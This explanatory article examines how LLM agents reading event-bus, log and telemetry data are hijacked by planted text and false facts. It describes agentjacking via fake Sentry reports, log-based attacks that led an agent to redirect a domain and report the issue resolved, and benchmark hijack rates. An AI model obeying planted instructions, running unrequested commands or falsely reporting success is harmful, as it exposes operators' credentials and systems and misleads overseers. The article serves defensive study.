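# Security of event-bus data read by language-model agents

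## How language-model agents read and act on event streams

An event bus is a messaging system that lets programs share data without calling each other directly. One program publishes a message recording an event, such as an order, a payment or a temperature reading, and any number of other programs read it when they are ready. Banks, delivery firms, hospitals and factories use event buses, and the open-source Apache Kafka is perhaps the best known. More recently, some of the programs reading these messages have been agents, which use a large language model (LLM) to choose actions and carry them out through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that queries a database, makes a payment or writes to the bus.

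Event streams pose a security risk to agents because messages often contain text that strangers wrote. Ordinary software stores such text or passes it on, but an agent reads it, chooses its next step partly based on it, and acts with whatever permissions its operator has granted.

### One message on the bus

Confluent, which sells a hosted version of Kafka, includes a sample message in its documentation for agents that run on message streams. In it, customer 42 writes, "I was charged twice for my last order. Can you help?" Following this message through the system introduces most of the vocabulary of event buses.

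The website's server is the producer, the program that writes the message. It sends the message to a broker, a server that receives, stores and delivers messages, and names a topic, in this case customer-messages. A topic is a named stream of messages; Apache Kafka's *Introduction* compares it to a folder and the messages to files in that folder. Kafka's documentation uses "event", "record" and "message" for the same thing, but here "message" means the record and "event" means what it reports, in this case the double charge. The payload consists of the customer's words and the other fields that the website fills in. An envelope around the payload holds data about the message, such as a key, a timestamp and optional headers. In the sample, the customer number is in the payload, so its value is whatever the producer put there.

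The broker appends the message to one of the topic's partitions, which Kafka uses to share a topic's load among several servers. The message gets a sequential number within that partition, called its offset. A consumer, meaning a program that reads messages, asks the broker for everything from a given offset onwards and keeps its place by the offset it has reached. Reading a message does not remove it. Any consumer with access can reread it any number of times until the retention period that the operator sets for the topic runs out. Confluent's consumer guide notes that a consumer can also return to an earlier offset and go through old messages again, which engineers call replay.

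Retention matters for agents because it can determine how far back they read. The sample agent starts from the earliest message the topic still holds, not from when it was deployed, so it could read a message written weeks before the agent was built.

Messages can also arrive twice. By default, Kafka delivers each message "at least once", according to Confluent's *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees*. If a producer receives no acknowledgement, it sends the message again, and if the first copy had arrived, the topic now holds both. Duplicate processing can also happen when a consumer crashes. A consumer usually processes a batch of messages and then saves its offset, which marks its position in the topic. If it crashes before saving, its replacement starts from the previous saved offset and processes the same messages again. This is harmless for a program that fills in a database row, since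 the second write can overwrite the first, but a program that sends payments could pay someone twice. Kafka supports exactly-once processing from one topic to another, but calls to an outside payment provider need additional safeguards against duplicates.

### How an agent attaches to the bus

The tightest connection runs the agent automatically on every message. In Confluent's sample, a statement in Flink SQL (a query language for streams) calls a support agent for each message in customer-messages. The agent has a model, a three-sentence instruction to be helpful and polite, and tools that look up accounts, search a knowledge base, and create or update support tickets. It can call tools up to five times per message, then writes its answer to another topic, support-responses, without a person reading anything in between. The output also includes the customer's original text word for word,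 so any person or agent that reads support-responses receives it too. A fraud-detection example on the same page has higher stakes because the last of its three agents, which examine payments in sequence, has a tool for blocking them.

Other agents act only when a person asks them to. Confluent runs servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects AI assistants to external tools. When a developer asks for the latest messages in a topic, the assistant calls a tool that returns between one and ten of them. According to Confluent, the assistant can access only the data that the developer's own account can access. If the question is vaguer, the agent has to explore. *AgileLog* (Bhat, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a message log that gives each agent its own isolated copy, describes an agent that first checks which streams exist, then samples a few messages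 to work out their format, and only then reads in bulk.

This looks safer than the automatic arrangement because a person is present, but it may be worse in one respect, since a developer's account can usually do far more than a support agent's. Confluent classes its managed servers as read-only for topics, but they can also create and run Flink SQL statements. The sample support agent is started by a Flink SQL statement that writes to a topic, so "read-only" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Before any change, the servers send the assistant program a confirmation request for the user. The program controls whether the user sees it, and Confluent warns that a program set to approve tool calls automatically might approve this request too.

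Agents can also use the bus to talk to each other. In Agent Mesh, a product from the messaging company Solace, every message between processes travels through the broker and no agent calls another directly, according to Solace's *Architecture Overview*. Solace says an agent delegates a task by publishing a request, and the agent subscribed to that topic does the work and responds. According to Solace's *The Event-Driven Mesh*, a production broker keeps the request on a durable queue until the recipient acknowledges it, so an agent that was offline still receives it when it reconnects. Apache EventMesh, an open-source project, has built something similar, which its *EventMesh A2A (Agent-to-Agent) Protocol* calls an "Agent Collaboration Bus". Unlike complaints and sensor readings, much of this traffic consists of requests for work that the receiving agent exists to fulfil, so an attacker who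 can publish there has little need to trick the agent.

### What the broker checks, and what it ignores

A broker can identify a connecting client from its certificate, password or token, then check that identity against an access control list, which states which identities may read or write each topic. Both checks are optional. Apache Kafka's *Security Model* states that a fresh installation accepts anonymous, unencrypted connections and applies no permission rules, a setup it describes as appropriate only in closed test environments. If a broker checks identity but has no permission rules, every client that logs in has full access. Encryption, also optional, protects messages as they cross the network but doesn't restrict what senders put in them.

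Some vendors add a check on the schema, the declared fields and types that a payload must have. Confluent's version, which is off by default, confirms that a registry lists the message's schema identification number for the topic, but it "doesn't inspect the data". StreamNative's *Schema ID validation* describes the same limit in another vendor's broker. A message can therefore carry a correct schema number and a payload that doesn't fit the schema. Even a stricter check that parsed the whole payload would accept the customer's complaint, because the schema requires only that the field contain text.

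Kafka deliberately treats the payload as an opaque string of bytes. Apache Kafka's *Messages* explains that no single data format would suit every application. That is a good reason, and the choice caused few problems while all consumers were ordinary programs. Judging the text requires a separate program. Red Hat, for instance, recommends a design in which a chatbot publishes raw user messages to one topic, a validation service republishes the acceptable ones to a second topic, and the language model reads only the second. The bus makes such a filter easy to add but doesn't make it accurate, and the broker delivers whatever the filter passes.

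### Fixed code and agents

Suppose the complaint goes to a conventional program that searches for the word "charged" and forwards matching messages to the billing queue. The customer can influence one thing, which queue the complaint lands in. Clever wording cannot make the program open a ticket in someone else's name, because no programmer wrote that step. (A bug in how the program parses its input could change this, which is how attacks on conventional software often work.)

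Bhat and colleagues note that a traditional application follows logic that programmers defined in advance, while an agent uses a model's reasoning to decide, as it runs, which steps will serve its goal. Because the agent reasons from the messages it reads, a message can lead to any actions the agent's tools permit, in any order, rather than only the branches that somebody coded.

In Confluent's sample code, the call that starts the agent passes the message's text and identifier but, presumably by accident, omits the customer's number, which the account-lookup tool needs. Unless a developer changes this, the agent has to take the number from the customer's own text, and a customer who types another person's number may well see that person's account details. The code is only a starting point, and the same page advises developers to validate all inputs, but the mistake is easy to make and involves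 no hidden instructions. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning one that has legitimate permissions and is tricked into using them on behalf of someone who lacks them.

### Indirect prompt injection and data poisoning

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the agent itself plants instructions in data the agent will read, so that the agent follows them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening model to approve it (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, December 2025). On an event bus, the instructions can be in a message's payload or in any envelope field the agent sees.

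Prompt injection works because a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Software combines the operator's instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls into one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with special markers showing where each part begins and ends. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only these markers distinguish the parts, and that the model has no architectural separation between them and processes the attacker's text through the same mechanism as the operator's. Developers can train a model to give the operator's part more weight, which strongly influences its behavior but doesn't guarantee that it will ignore an attacker's instructions.

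David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the user's input as a command. He sees no equivalent for language models, which only predict the next token, and thinks it quite possible that none will come. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and to limit what it can do once somebody has confused it. His argument is about how present models work, so a new architecture could weaken it, but it seems the right assumption for anyone connecting an agent to an event bus today.

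The boundary is even less clear for agents that run on every message. The sample support agent receives the customer's message as its input, where a user's request would normally go, and is supposed to act on it. For example, a customer who asks for a ticket should get one. Such a request differs from an injection in whether the customer is entitled to what it asks for, which the agent cannot determine from the text alone.

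Data poisoning means planting false but well-formed data so that an agent reaches a wrong conclusion. In machine learning the phrase often means corrupting training data, but here the target is the live data that a trained model reads. In a maintenance example from Confluent, a query computes the hourly count, average, volatility, maximum and minimum of each device's sensor readings. The agent sees only these figures and uses them to recommend repairs, with an urgency and a list of parts. Suppose a machine reports 60 readings of 70 degrees in an hour, and an attacker who can write to the topic adds 20 readings of 130. The average rises to 85 and the maximum to 130, so the agent may recommend repairs and parts for a healthy machine even if its reasoning is sound. A filter that looks for suspicious language would miss the attack because the false readings are only numbers and contain no instructions.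 Poisoning also works on conventional programs, and the same readings would set off a simple temperature alarm, but an agent has more ways to act on the false conclusion.

### A shop that pays refunds

The attacks are easier to compare on a single system. Picture an online shop with the following topics.

| Topic | Who writes to it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| customer-messages | the web form's server, for anyone who fills in the form | triage agent |
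| ticket-summaries | triage agent | refund agent |
| orders | the shop's order system | refund agent |
| refund-requests | refund agent | payment service |

The complaint about the double charge enters through the form. The triage agent summarizes it briefly. The refund agent reads the summary, looks for the two charges in orders, and publishes a refund request with an amount. The payment service, which is conventional code, executes every request it receives. The shop is made up, but the first half of its system closely resembles Confluent's support agent. Red Hat's sketch of a marketing assistant also begins with a public form whose contents a language model later reads.

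The customer's text has some effect on what appears in refund-requests, even though each permission in the table looks reasonable and neither the customer nor the triage agent can write there. The text has this effect through two models, the second of which reads the first one's output. The orders topic is the only input in the chain that doesn't derive from the customer's text, so much of the chain's security depends on whether the refund agent actually consults it.

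An outsider using the form has the least access. They control one text field and can submit it as often as the form allows. The broker attributes all of these messages to the web server, because that is the program that connected, so it cannot distinguish between customers. The outsider can affect anything further downstream only through the agents.

A compromised producer is a program with valid credentials that an attacker controls, such as an order system after someone steals its password. The attacker can fill in every field, including amounts and customer numbers, and can record purchases that never took place. These events reach the broker from a known identity acting within its permissions. Kafka's developers take a similar position on administrators. Their security model treats an authorized operation by a trusted identity as expected behaviour, not a vulnerability.

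A rogue agent acts against its operator's intentions while holding its operator's permissions. Text from an outsider may have steered it, somebody may have tampered with its instructions or tools, or the model itself may have seriously malfunctioned. If the triage agent goes rogue, the refund agent still receives summaries in the usual format from the usual sender.

The careless insider causes harm by accident. An engineer testing a new version of the refund agent rewinds it to the start of ticket-summaries, forgetting that the payment service is live, and the agent issues last month's refunds again. A colleague gives the triage agent write access to every topic because a narrower rule was taking too long to write. A developer with automatic approval switched on asks an AI assistant to look over customer-messages, and whatever the outsider typed into the form reaches an agent with the developer's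 permissions.

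## Instructions hidden in message text

Suppose an outsider fills in a shop's complaint form. The first two sentences describe a double charge, and the third is a fake internal note in which the billing department confirms the double charge and asks for the ticket to be marked as verified.

The form's server puts the text into a message and publishes it to customer-messages. The message passes every check, since the server may write to that topic and the schema requires only that the field contain text. The server may also have escaped the text, replacing characters that have a special meaning to a database with harmless codes. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on agents that query databases, explains that escaping works against SQL injection because a parser with well-defined rules reads the query, so a syntactic fix is enough. A language model has no list of special characters.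 The outsider's third sentence contains only letters and full stops, so escaping doesn't change its meaning.

Next, the triage agent reads the message. Its software puts the outsider's text in the model's input along with the operator's instructions, and the model responds with a tool call that writes a summary to ticket-summaries, describing the charge as verified by billing. The software runs the call with the triage agent's credentials, and the broker accepts it because the agent may write there, so the outsider doesn't need to steal a password or break a permission rule.

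The model might also have ignored the third sentence or reported it as suspicious. Researchers have measured how often such text misleads models, mainly by testing them on logs and error reports. These resemble a bus in the most important respect, because ordinary software stores strangers' words there and an agent with tools reads them later. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry, the data that software emits about its own operation, as a channel that an adversary can write to, and the same is true of customer-messages. The measured rates may not apply to a bus, though, because an agent that debugs software looks for fixes, so a planted fix suits its task unusually well. An attacker using the shop's form would need text that suits a refund.

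### A public key that can only write

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from other companies' software. When a web page fails in a visitor's browser, code on the page sends Sentry a report for the company's developers to read. The code needs a key, called a data source name (DSN), which any visitor can find because the code runs in the browser. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* describes these keys as safe to publish because they let people submit new reports but not read anything. On the same page, Sentry concedes that a stranger could send a company any information they liked, but calls this rare and notes that customers can block addresses or replace the key.

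This reasoning is sound when people are the ones reading the reports. A developer who opens a fake report loses a few minutes. A very good fake might persuade someone to paste a command into a terminal, but the attacker has to fool each person separately. An agent, however, acts on the reports it reads, with the permissions of whoever started it. A stranger with a key that only allows writing to Sentry therefore has some chance of running commands on a developer's computer. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes the same change for text in a database, which does nothing until an agent reads it and may treat it as an instruction.

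In June 2026 Tenet Security, a start-up that sells protection against rogue agents, demonstrated an attack of this kind and named it "agentjacking". The attacker copies the Sentry key from the page's source code and uses it to send a false error report without logging in. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* explains that the report contains Markdown, a simple notation for headings and formatting, in its message field and in the names of its data fields. The attacker's text includes a section on resolving the error, which contains a command. Coding agents read Sentry through an MCP server, whose output makes this text look identical to Sentry's guidance. When a developer asks the agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetches the false report along with the real ones and runs the command with the developer's privileges. Tenet Security's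 *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) lists what the command could then reach, including cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private code repositories.

Tenet found 2,388 organizations with keys that would accept a false report. An attack would not necessarily have worked on all of them, since some may have no agent reading their errors. More than 100 agents acted on planted reports in what Tenet calls controlled testing, and TechSpective (2026) reports that one belonged to a company worth roughly $250 billion. The success rate was 85% across popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor The Next Web's *Agentjacking* gives the number of attempts, so the rate is hard to compare with the academic results, and Tenet has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious. The mechanism is simple, though, and Sentry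 did not dispute it. Tenet also found that agents ran the command even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data.

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. According to The Next Web, Sentry agreed that the problem existed but described it as "technically not defensible" and left the underlying design alone. It did add a filter that blocks one particular string, but an attacker can get past it by changing the string. Still, Sentry has a point, because genuine error messages often contain text that users typed, and no server can reliably tell a planted sentence from a strange but real one. Sentry could presumably keep strangers' Markdown from looking like its own guidance, for instance by delivering it in a separate, clearly marked field, but the planted text would still reach the agent.

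Two months later Tenet showed a version in which a security product delivers the attack. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes an attack through Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects web traffic. Cloudflare's firewall blocks a malicious request and logs it word for word. When an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked request, the agent follows the instructions in it, changes settings so that the web address of the analyst's company leads to the attacker, and reports the issue as resolved. Tenet says this worked 9 times out of 10 against Claude Code.

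Many event-bus consumers move messages they cannot process to a separate dead-letter topic for later review. An agent assigned to review them reads the messages that other checks rejected, so an outsider can get text in front of it by sending a malformed message.

### LogJack

The most detailed public numbers come from *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), which tested eight models in April 2026 as debugging assistants for Amazon's cloud. Shah wrote 42 texts and placed them in five kinds of record, such as application logs and the output of software builds. Ten were harmless controls and 32 contained attacks. Six of the attacks tried to make the agent run the attacker's own code, and the rest had aims such as widening permissions, stealing data or changing settings. Some attacks openly announced an override in capital letters. Others imitated ordinary operations, following a believable error with a fix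 that cited an invented procedure number. A third group split the command across lines or hid it in structured data.

Each agent had three tools for reading records and two for running commands. The test program intercepted the commands instead of running them and ended the conversation at the first dangerous one. Each model faced every attack five times under each of three sets of instructions, for 160 trials per model for each set. The "active" instructions told the agent that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" instructions added that it should report its findings and not execute any fixes, and the "encouraged" instructions told it to execute fixes directly. Shah counted a trial as a hijack only if the first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. He separately counted trials with any dangerous command, whether or not the attacker had asked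 for it.

| Model | Hijacked, active | Hijacked, passive | Any dangerous command, active | Any dangerous command on harmless records, active | Attack noticed, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% | 0 of 160 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% | 10 of 160 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% | 15 of 160 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% | 14 of 160 |
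| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% | 16 of 160 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% | 34 of 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% | 128 of 160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 115 of 160 |

The models differed widely, and for several of them the rate of running the planted command word for word understates how often they did something dangerous. Devstral ran the command in about one trial in six but did something dangerous in more than half. Six of the eight models ran the attacker's own code at least some of the time, while the two Claude models never did. The wording of the attack also mattered. GPT-4o resisted one obvious attack in all five trials but obeyed one disguised as a standard procedure in all five. When Devstral attached the wider permissions requested in another planted text, it explained that the logs documented the resolution.

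Telling the agent not to execute fixes helped more than anything else Shah tried, bringing every model except Llama to 2% or below. Tenet found that coding agents ignored an instruction to distrust outside data, but following that instruction requires an agent to work out which text is untrusted, and the attacker is trying to corrupt that judgement. An agent can follow an order to execute nothing without judging any of the text it reads.

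Shah did not test an instruction of the second kind, so this explanation is tentative. The first kind isn't an option for many agents on a bus anyway. A shop can tell a debugging assistant only to report, but a refund agent must be able to request refunds.

The test gave its agents tools that accept any command. Shah notes that agents with narrower tools would be less affected, so his rates are an upper bound for those agents. The patterns he used to detect dangerous commands were also unvalidated.

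### Noticing an attack and acting anyway

Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the attack in 115 of 160 active trials and ran a dangerous command in 31. Shah concludes that detection and resistance are separate abilities, but the totals alone don't prove this, because all 31 trials with a dangerous command could have been among the 45 in which Sonnet didn't notice the attack. The same is true of Claude Opus 4.6, which didn't notice the attack in 32 trials and ran a dangerous command in 25.

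Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one planted text as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address. But it treated that obvious part as the whole attack and ran the rest of the command, which changed a production setting.

There is also good reason to expect this in general. When a model detects an attack, it writes that it has done so, but nothing in the agent's software stops the agent in response. The operator's instruction to fix the fault still stands, so the model continues, and it may base its diagnosis on the same log. Sonnet never ran a planted command. It came up with all 31 of its dangerous commands itself, but the planted text probably influenced them, since Sonnet ran none on the harmless records. That inference fails for Opus, which ran dangerous commands on 18% of harmless records, slightly more often than on the attacks. Some of the apparently successful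 attacks on Opus may therefore reflect the model's overeagerness instead of the planted text.

### Newer models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since Shah's tests, and GPT-4o was already old when he ran them. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, offers limited support for the hope that better models will solve the problem. It combined 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios and ran 19 models through 41,824 attacks. A substantial share of the attacks succeeded, the models rarely refused explicitly, and greater capability alone did not make a model robust. Strengthening the agent's instructions was the most effective single defence, and its effects on ordinary work varied from model to model.

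So an operator has to test the particular model with the tools and instructions it will use, and repeat the test after an upgrade. Choosing the model carefully is still worthwhile, because the gap between 86% and 0% in Shah's table is larger than the effect of most defences.

### Plausible text beats blunt commands

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) found that telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions, which is still many people's idea of prompt injection, barely works any more, even on a small model. In their tests, GPT-4o mini acted as a security analyst, reading synthetic logs of attacks and harmless traffic. It had no tools, and it labelled entries, summarized them or recommended a response. The attacker tried to make a real intrusion pass as harmless.

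The experiments covered all 48 combinations of four kinds of planted text, four levels of defence and the three tasks, with 120 malicious entries in each. When the model labelled entries with no defence in place, direct orders never succeeded, but text that claimed to come from a senior member of the security team succeeded in 68% of cases. Summaries were the weakest point. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a forged verdict, corrupted 96% of them without making the model explicitly label an entry benign. The model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, so a monitor that looked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these. This weakness is relevant to the shop because its triage agent's whole job is to write summaries.

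Results on hidden instructions can go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier research, which predicted that direct orders would work 92% of the time, but the rate with the real model was 0%. Their own results come from one model and artificial logs, and may go out of date just as quickly.

The strongest evidence for plausible text comes from *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026). AIOps means using AI to run computer systems. The agents in this study diagnosed faults in three realistic test applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site. The attacker had no knowledge of the system's internals and no privileged account. A program first explored each application's public pages, then sent malformed requests with the attack text in every field it could change, such as usernames,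 URLs of missing pages and the browser's user-agent string. Applications tend to log the input that caused an error, so some of this text ended up in the telemetry. The flood of errors also set off an alert, which started the agent.

The attack text gives a believable cause for errors that the attacker has just created and recommends a fix, such as going back to an older program version that has a known security hole. The fix may be worded as a command, but nothing in the text tells the agent to abandon its task. The agent's task is to diagnose the errors, and the text supplies a diagnosis that requires little work. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking, after the tendency of AI systems to take unintended shortcuts to a goal.

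Across 180 trials with two types of agent and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agent adopted the attacker's fix 90% of the time. GPT-4.1 resisted slightly better than GPT-4o, but most attacks on it still succeeded. Ten standard injection phrases, tested on the combination of agent and model that had been easiest to attack, never worked, and the agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of those runs. The agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing, in one case by adding the server's exact version number, which the attacker hadn't supplied. An engineer reviewing the proposal would see correct details from the company's own system and have more reason to approve it.

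The booking site was the hardest target, at 82%. The only telemetry the attacker could reach there was a record of requested web addresses, and the encoding that web addresses require mangled the attacker's text. This encoding hindered the attack more than the agent's judgement did, which suggests how to build a defence.

### Filters and sanitization

A filter tries to recognize an attack by its content. Red Hat's design, which puts a validation service between a raw topic and a clean one, depends on some kind of filter, and several companies sell them. Shah tested four of them on his 32 attacks. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught only the most obvious one, and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless record. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of tool calls. Shah reports that the filters recognized the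 same texts once he removed the surrounding log format. He suspects that timestamps, service names and error codes make the text look like routine operations, which the classifiers have learned to pass.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the same Microsoft filter and two others, with similar results. The Microsoft filter and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every one of their attack texts, and DataSentinel, a research system trained against attackers who adapt, caught 15%. None of the three flagged any harmless text. The misses are understandable because the attack text didn't try to override the agent's task, and a sentence recommending a downgrade may be good advice, depending on who wrote it and whether it's true.

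Pandey and Bhujang compared simpler measures that any developer could add. One wrapped each log field in tags and told the model that the contents were data. Another also replaced suspicious phrases, and a third combined the tags with a fixed set of permitted answers. The average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3%, 13.2% and 11.8% respectively. These averages understate the risk because they include two kinds of attack that rarely worked even without a defence, and an attacker will choose a more effective kind. Against the permitted-answers defence, the best attack still succeeded in 33% of labelling cases and 38% of summaries. Restricting the answers can't help much once the planted text has changed how the model interprets the evidence, because the model then picks the wrong answer from the permitted list.

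AIOpsShield, a sanitization defence by Pasquini and colleagues, removes all text that an outsider could have written, whatever it says. Before the agent goes live, the defender runs the attack program against their own application with a unique marker string in place of the attack text, then searches the telemetry for the marker. Outsiders can fill any field where it appears. A language model writes a pattern for each kind of log entry that contains such a field, and the defender should check the patterns by hand. Once the agent is running, the software uses the patterns to find the outsider's text in incoming entries and replace it with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused forty errors. Human engineers can still read the originals.

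The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 patterns. With the defence in place, no attack succeeded. To test whether the defence hindered normal work, the researchers gave an agent 12 ordinary faults to handle, three times each, with no attack. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 of 36 without it.

This is the best result of any defence against planted text in these studies, but it depends on three stated conditions. The defender must be able to list the kinds of telemetry in advance, the entries must have enough structure for a pattern to match the dangerous field, and the agent must be able to do its work without the text written by outsiders. The defence fails if an attacker finds a field that the search missed, or reaches the agent by another route, such as a malicious tool. It presumably also needs a new search whenever a software update adds a log entry.

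Only some topics on an event bus meet these conditions. In the shop's orders topic, most fields are numbers, dates and codes, so the shop could replace the few that customers fill in, such as a delivery note, without making the refund agent less effective. In customer-messages, the triage agent needs the customer's words to do its job, so the shop can't replace them with a label. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* sums up the desired policy as keeping unsanitized data out of the prompt, but no sanitizer can do that for customer-messages and still leave a useful message. The shop has to rely on limiting what the agent can do after it reads a message.

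### How many tries an attacker needs

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the planted command in none of 160 trials, but a model with a small weakness could also get through 160 trials by luck. Shah's 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0% to 2.3%. His method sets the upper limit at 2.3% because, at that rate, the attack would still fail 160 times in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.977¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.025).

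An outsider with access to a web form can try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2.3%, the top of the interval, the attacker has about a 50% chance of success in 30 tries and a 90% chance in 100. If p is 0.1%, the chance is about 10% in 100 tries and 63% in 1,000. The real rate may be far below 2.3%, even zero, but 160 trials can't establish that. Pasquini and colleagues also note, for their hardest target, that an attacker needs only one success over many attempts.

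Real attempts are not independent, however, so an estimate that assumes independence can be too high or too low. Sending the same text a hundred times gains little if the model reliably refuses it. GPT-4o, for example, refused one attack in all five trials and was hijacked by another in all five. Such consistency would also widen Shah's interval. If the five trials of each text tend to come out alike, his 160 trials are closer to 32 independent ones, and zero successes in 32 is compatible with a success rate of almost 11%. Defenders may also block an address that sends a hundred strange complaints, or read the messages.

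A capable attacker, though, changes the text after each failure. Tenet had one AI agent write attacks against another, in separate sessions with no shared memory. Each refusal revealed something about the wording the target would accept, which made the next attempt more likely to succeed, and eventually the target ran the attack. An attacker who knows which model a company uses can do this testing on their own account and send the company only the version that works, so the company's logs show a single message.

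An event bus can give an attack more than one chance to work without the attacker sending it again. An agent may read a message twice because the bus delivered it twice or because a consumer reread it after a crash. Most agents choose their words with some randomness, so a model that refuses the text on the first reading may follow it on the second. Replaying a month of customer-messages through a new version of the triage agent also repeats all the old attacks in them, against a model that may not have been tested on those attacks.

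## False facts in valid messages

Even the false error explanations that Pasquini and colleagues planted included a suggested fix, but an attacker can send the falsehood alone. For example, a customer who was charged once can report being charged twice, in the words an honest customer would use. A stranger can also send many small reports, none of which deserves attention alone, that together shift an average or a failure rate that an agent acts on, as the extra temperature readings did with the maintenance agent.

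Schemas and injection filters can't detect a false report of a software failure, because it has the same fields as a true one and contains no instructions. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, explain why a better filter wouldn't help much. If a fabricated report and a genuine one have the same wording, they differ only in "a truth value that is not a function of the text", so a filter that reads only the text can block more fabrications only by also blocking more genuine reports. Careless fabrications may still be detectable from their text, but detecting a well-made one requires information from outside the message.

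### Experiments on market and sensor feeds

Wang and Saxena measured how often false facts changed the decisions of a stock-trading agent. The agent, built on GPT-4o mini, received price indicators and news about one of 15 US stocks and decided whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares. The researchers added one invented item to this input. In 150 control runs with nothing added, the decision never changed. False information changed it in 62% of 3,750 runs, and injected instructions did so in 14% of 3,000, or 16% if instructions targeting tools the agent didn't have are excluded. Some of the false information resembled an instruction, since it told the agent to decide on a few selected indicators alone. But the kind least like an instruction, a single invented news fact, changed the decision most often, in 79% of runs.

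Two invented facts changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time. One was the arrest of a chief executive, and the other was the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue. In a small test on a single stock, removing the named source or the urgent tone from the arrest report cut its success from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. Deleting such cues isn't a workable defense, because genuine breaking news has them too. The invented fact still worked every time with up to 240 other headlines in the feed. Those headlines were general market commentary, so the test doesn't show what would happen if other reports contradicted the false one.

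Invented facts succeeded less often against more capable models, but the success rate was still high. In a replay on five stocks, they succeeded in 100% of trials against GPT-4o mini, 93% against GPT-4o and 43% against GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its decision in 46% of trials when the invented item appeared as an ordinary headline, and in none when the test software marked the item as adversarial. The 46% figure is more relevant to an event bus because false messages there carry no such mark.

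*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replayed a month of prices for about 100 large US stocks to agents that started with $5,000. An agent that chose its own tools earned 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% with invented news. In another test, a false price feed showed Microsoft down 61% and Apple down 60% in one day, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on the two. The feed then showed a rebound, and the agent sold everything. A day later it reasoned as if it still owned the Apple shares.

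False data about the agent's own account did the most damage. One agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, kept receiving messages that it held a stock it had already sold. It kept selling, which left it owing shares in a rising market, and lost 61% of its money. The tool-choosing agent received false messages that it held none of a stock, and bought more at every step. Its return rose from 7.8% to 9.8%, so an operator watching only the profits would have had no reason to investigate. The returns mean little because they cover one month and ignore trading costs, but the repeated buying and selling follows directly from the false data.

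The test closest to an event bus used a simulated robot. ROS 2, a common robot software framework, passes sensor readings between programs through topics, and by default any program on the network can publish to them. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) sent forged laser range-finder readings to one of these topics. Ordinary code turned the readings into a description of which directions were clear and added it to the model's instructions. In all 90 runs the model did what the forged readings implied, either turning away from an obstacle that didn't exist or stopping. Dorzhiev's filter for written and spoken commands caught many injected instructions but didn't inspect the sensor channel.

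Dorzhiev's 90 runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because they repeated three forged patterns 30 times each on one model with the randomness turned off. The robot received no genuine readings alongside the forged ones, and a conventional robot would presumably have stopped too. Dorzhiev points out that the same attacker could have published motion commands directly. Forging the readings is stealthier, because the logs then show a robot sensibly avoiding an obstacle.

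### A malicious library with a good record

Sometimes the agent never reads the false messages, only a statistic that ordinary code has computed from them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, but they invented it to illustrate a threat and did not test it.

In the scenario, a coding agent recommends Python libraries to developers, based on telemetry about how often code that uses each library runs successfully. The attacker sends false failure reports for secure libraries, such as the encryption library cryptography, and false success reports for a malicious one. The analytics software then rates the malicious library as more reliable, and the agent recommends it to other users. On an event bus, each report would be a valid message in a topic of execution results. The agent would see only the success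 rates, and the malicious library would have the better rate. The agent's reasoning could therefore be flawless, and someone who read a transcript of it would find nothing wrong.

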